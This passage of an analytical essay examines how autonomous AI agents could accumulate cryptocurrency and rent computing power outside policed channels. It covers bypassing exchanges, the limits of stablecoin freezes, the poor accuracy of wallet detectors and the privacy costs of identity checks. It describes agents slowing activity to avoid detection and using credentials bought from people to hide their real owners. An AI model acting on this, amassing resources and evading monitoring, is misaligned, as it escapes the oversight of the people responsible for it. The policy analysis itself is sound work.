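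An agent can, however, avoid exchanges more easily than North Korea can. North Korea wants fuel and weapons parts, whose sellers mostly expect ordinary money, so it has to convert its crypto through an off-ramp. An agent mainly wants computing power, and some hosts accept crypto directly, so it can bypass the exchanges that police watch, at least while its purchases are small. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, $1 billion would rent about 57,000 H100 processors for a year, far too many to rent unnoticed.

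The police were also trying to recover stolen property. Tether and Circle froze billions within hours because nobody doubted that the money belonged to Binance's customers. If an agent had earned the same sum by lawful trading, neither the issuers nor the FBI would have had a reason to act.

### The size of the open system

Tether has frozen $6 billion over the years, equal to only about 2 per cent of the stablecoins in circulation, which passed $300 billion in October 2025. DeFi contracts held deposits worth roughly $120 billion at the end of 2025, according to the data site DefiLlama, though the fall in crypto prices since then has probably reduced that figure.

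The amount of money beyond any issuer's reach is much larger. At the late-November prices implied by the Binance reports, all 20 million bitcoin were worth about $1.3 trillion and all ether about $210 billion. An agent with $1 billion in bitcoin would own less than 0.1 per cent of the supply. It could hold that much without disturbing the market, though selling it quickly could disturb it.

Stablecoin transaction volume is a poor guide to how much an agent could earn from customers. ForkLog reports that people and programs sent a record $10.5 trillion in stablecoins in January 2026. With about $300 billion in circulation, each dollar would have changed address around 35 times that month. That is too often for ordinary purchases, so much of the volume must be trading, or owners moving money between their own wallets.

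### Telling agents from people, and what it costs

To limit what agents accumulate, authorities first have to know which wallets belong to agents. Some patterns suggest that software controls a wallet, such as activity at every hour of the day or a payment within a second of some event. But as with x402, ordinary scripts look much the same, and an agent could easily slow down. Marino and Juels propose adapting banks' fraud-detection systems to look for agents, which would require many confirmed examples. Wu warns that data on this whole area barely exists.

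Even a good detector of AI agents would mostly flag people. Suppose agents run 10,000 of a million active wallets. A detector that recognises 90 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other wallets would flag 9,000 agents and 49,500 people, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged wallets would belong to agents. That might be accurate enough for deciding whom to investigate, but it is far too inaccurate for freezing money automatically.

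Simpler filters already affect innocent people. Daodu points out that an issuer can freeze the funds of someone who unknowingly accepted stolen tokens in a private trade. In August 2022 a prankster sent 0.1 ether from Tornado Cash to well-known people, and the website of the lending service Aave then blocked some of them.

Identifying every user would work better than guessing, but it would expose a lot of personal information. A bank can see its customers' payments but mostly keeps them private. On a public ledger, anyone who learns that an address belongs to Alice can see every payment she has made from it and follow her later ones. Identity documents can also be stolen from the companies that check them. In 2025 criminals bribed support workers at Coinbase and obtained personal data on almost 70,000 customers, including images of identity documents.

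The EU is nevertheless moving to identify more crypto users. From July 2027, it will bar crypto companies from offering anonymous accounts or handling coins designed to hide transactions. The rules don't ban self-custody, so an agent that never deals with such a company can carry on, but law-abiding users who deal with one will have to identify themselves.

A less intrusive option is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves one fact without revealing the rest. Tornado Cash used this method for withdrawals. An agent could use it to show a cloud company that a verified person stands behind it without giving that person's name, and a court could still have the power to order the name disclosed if the agent committed fraud. But someone would have to verify the person first, and people who need money might sell their credentials to agents whose real owners want to stay hidden. The court would then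 get the seller's name instead of the owner's.
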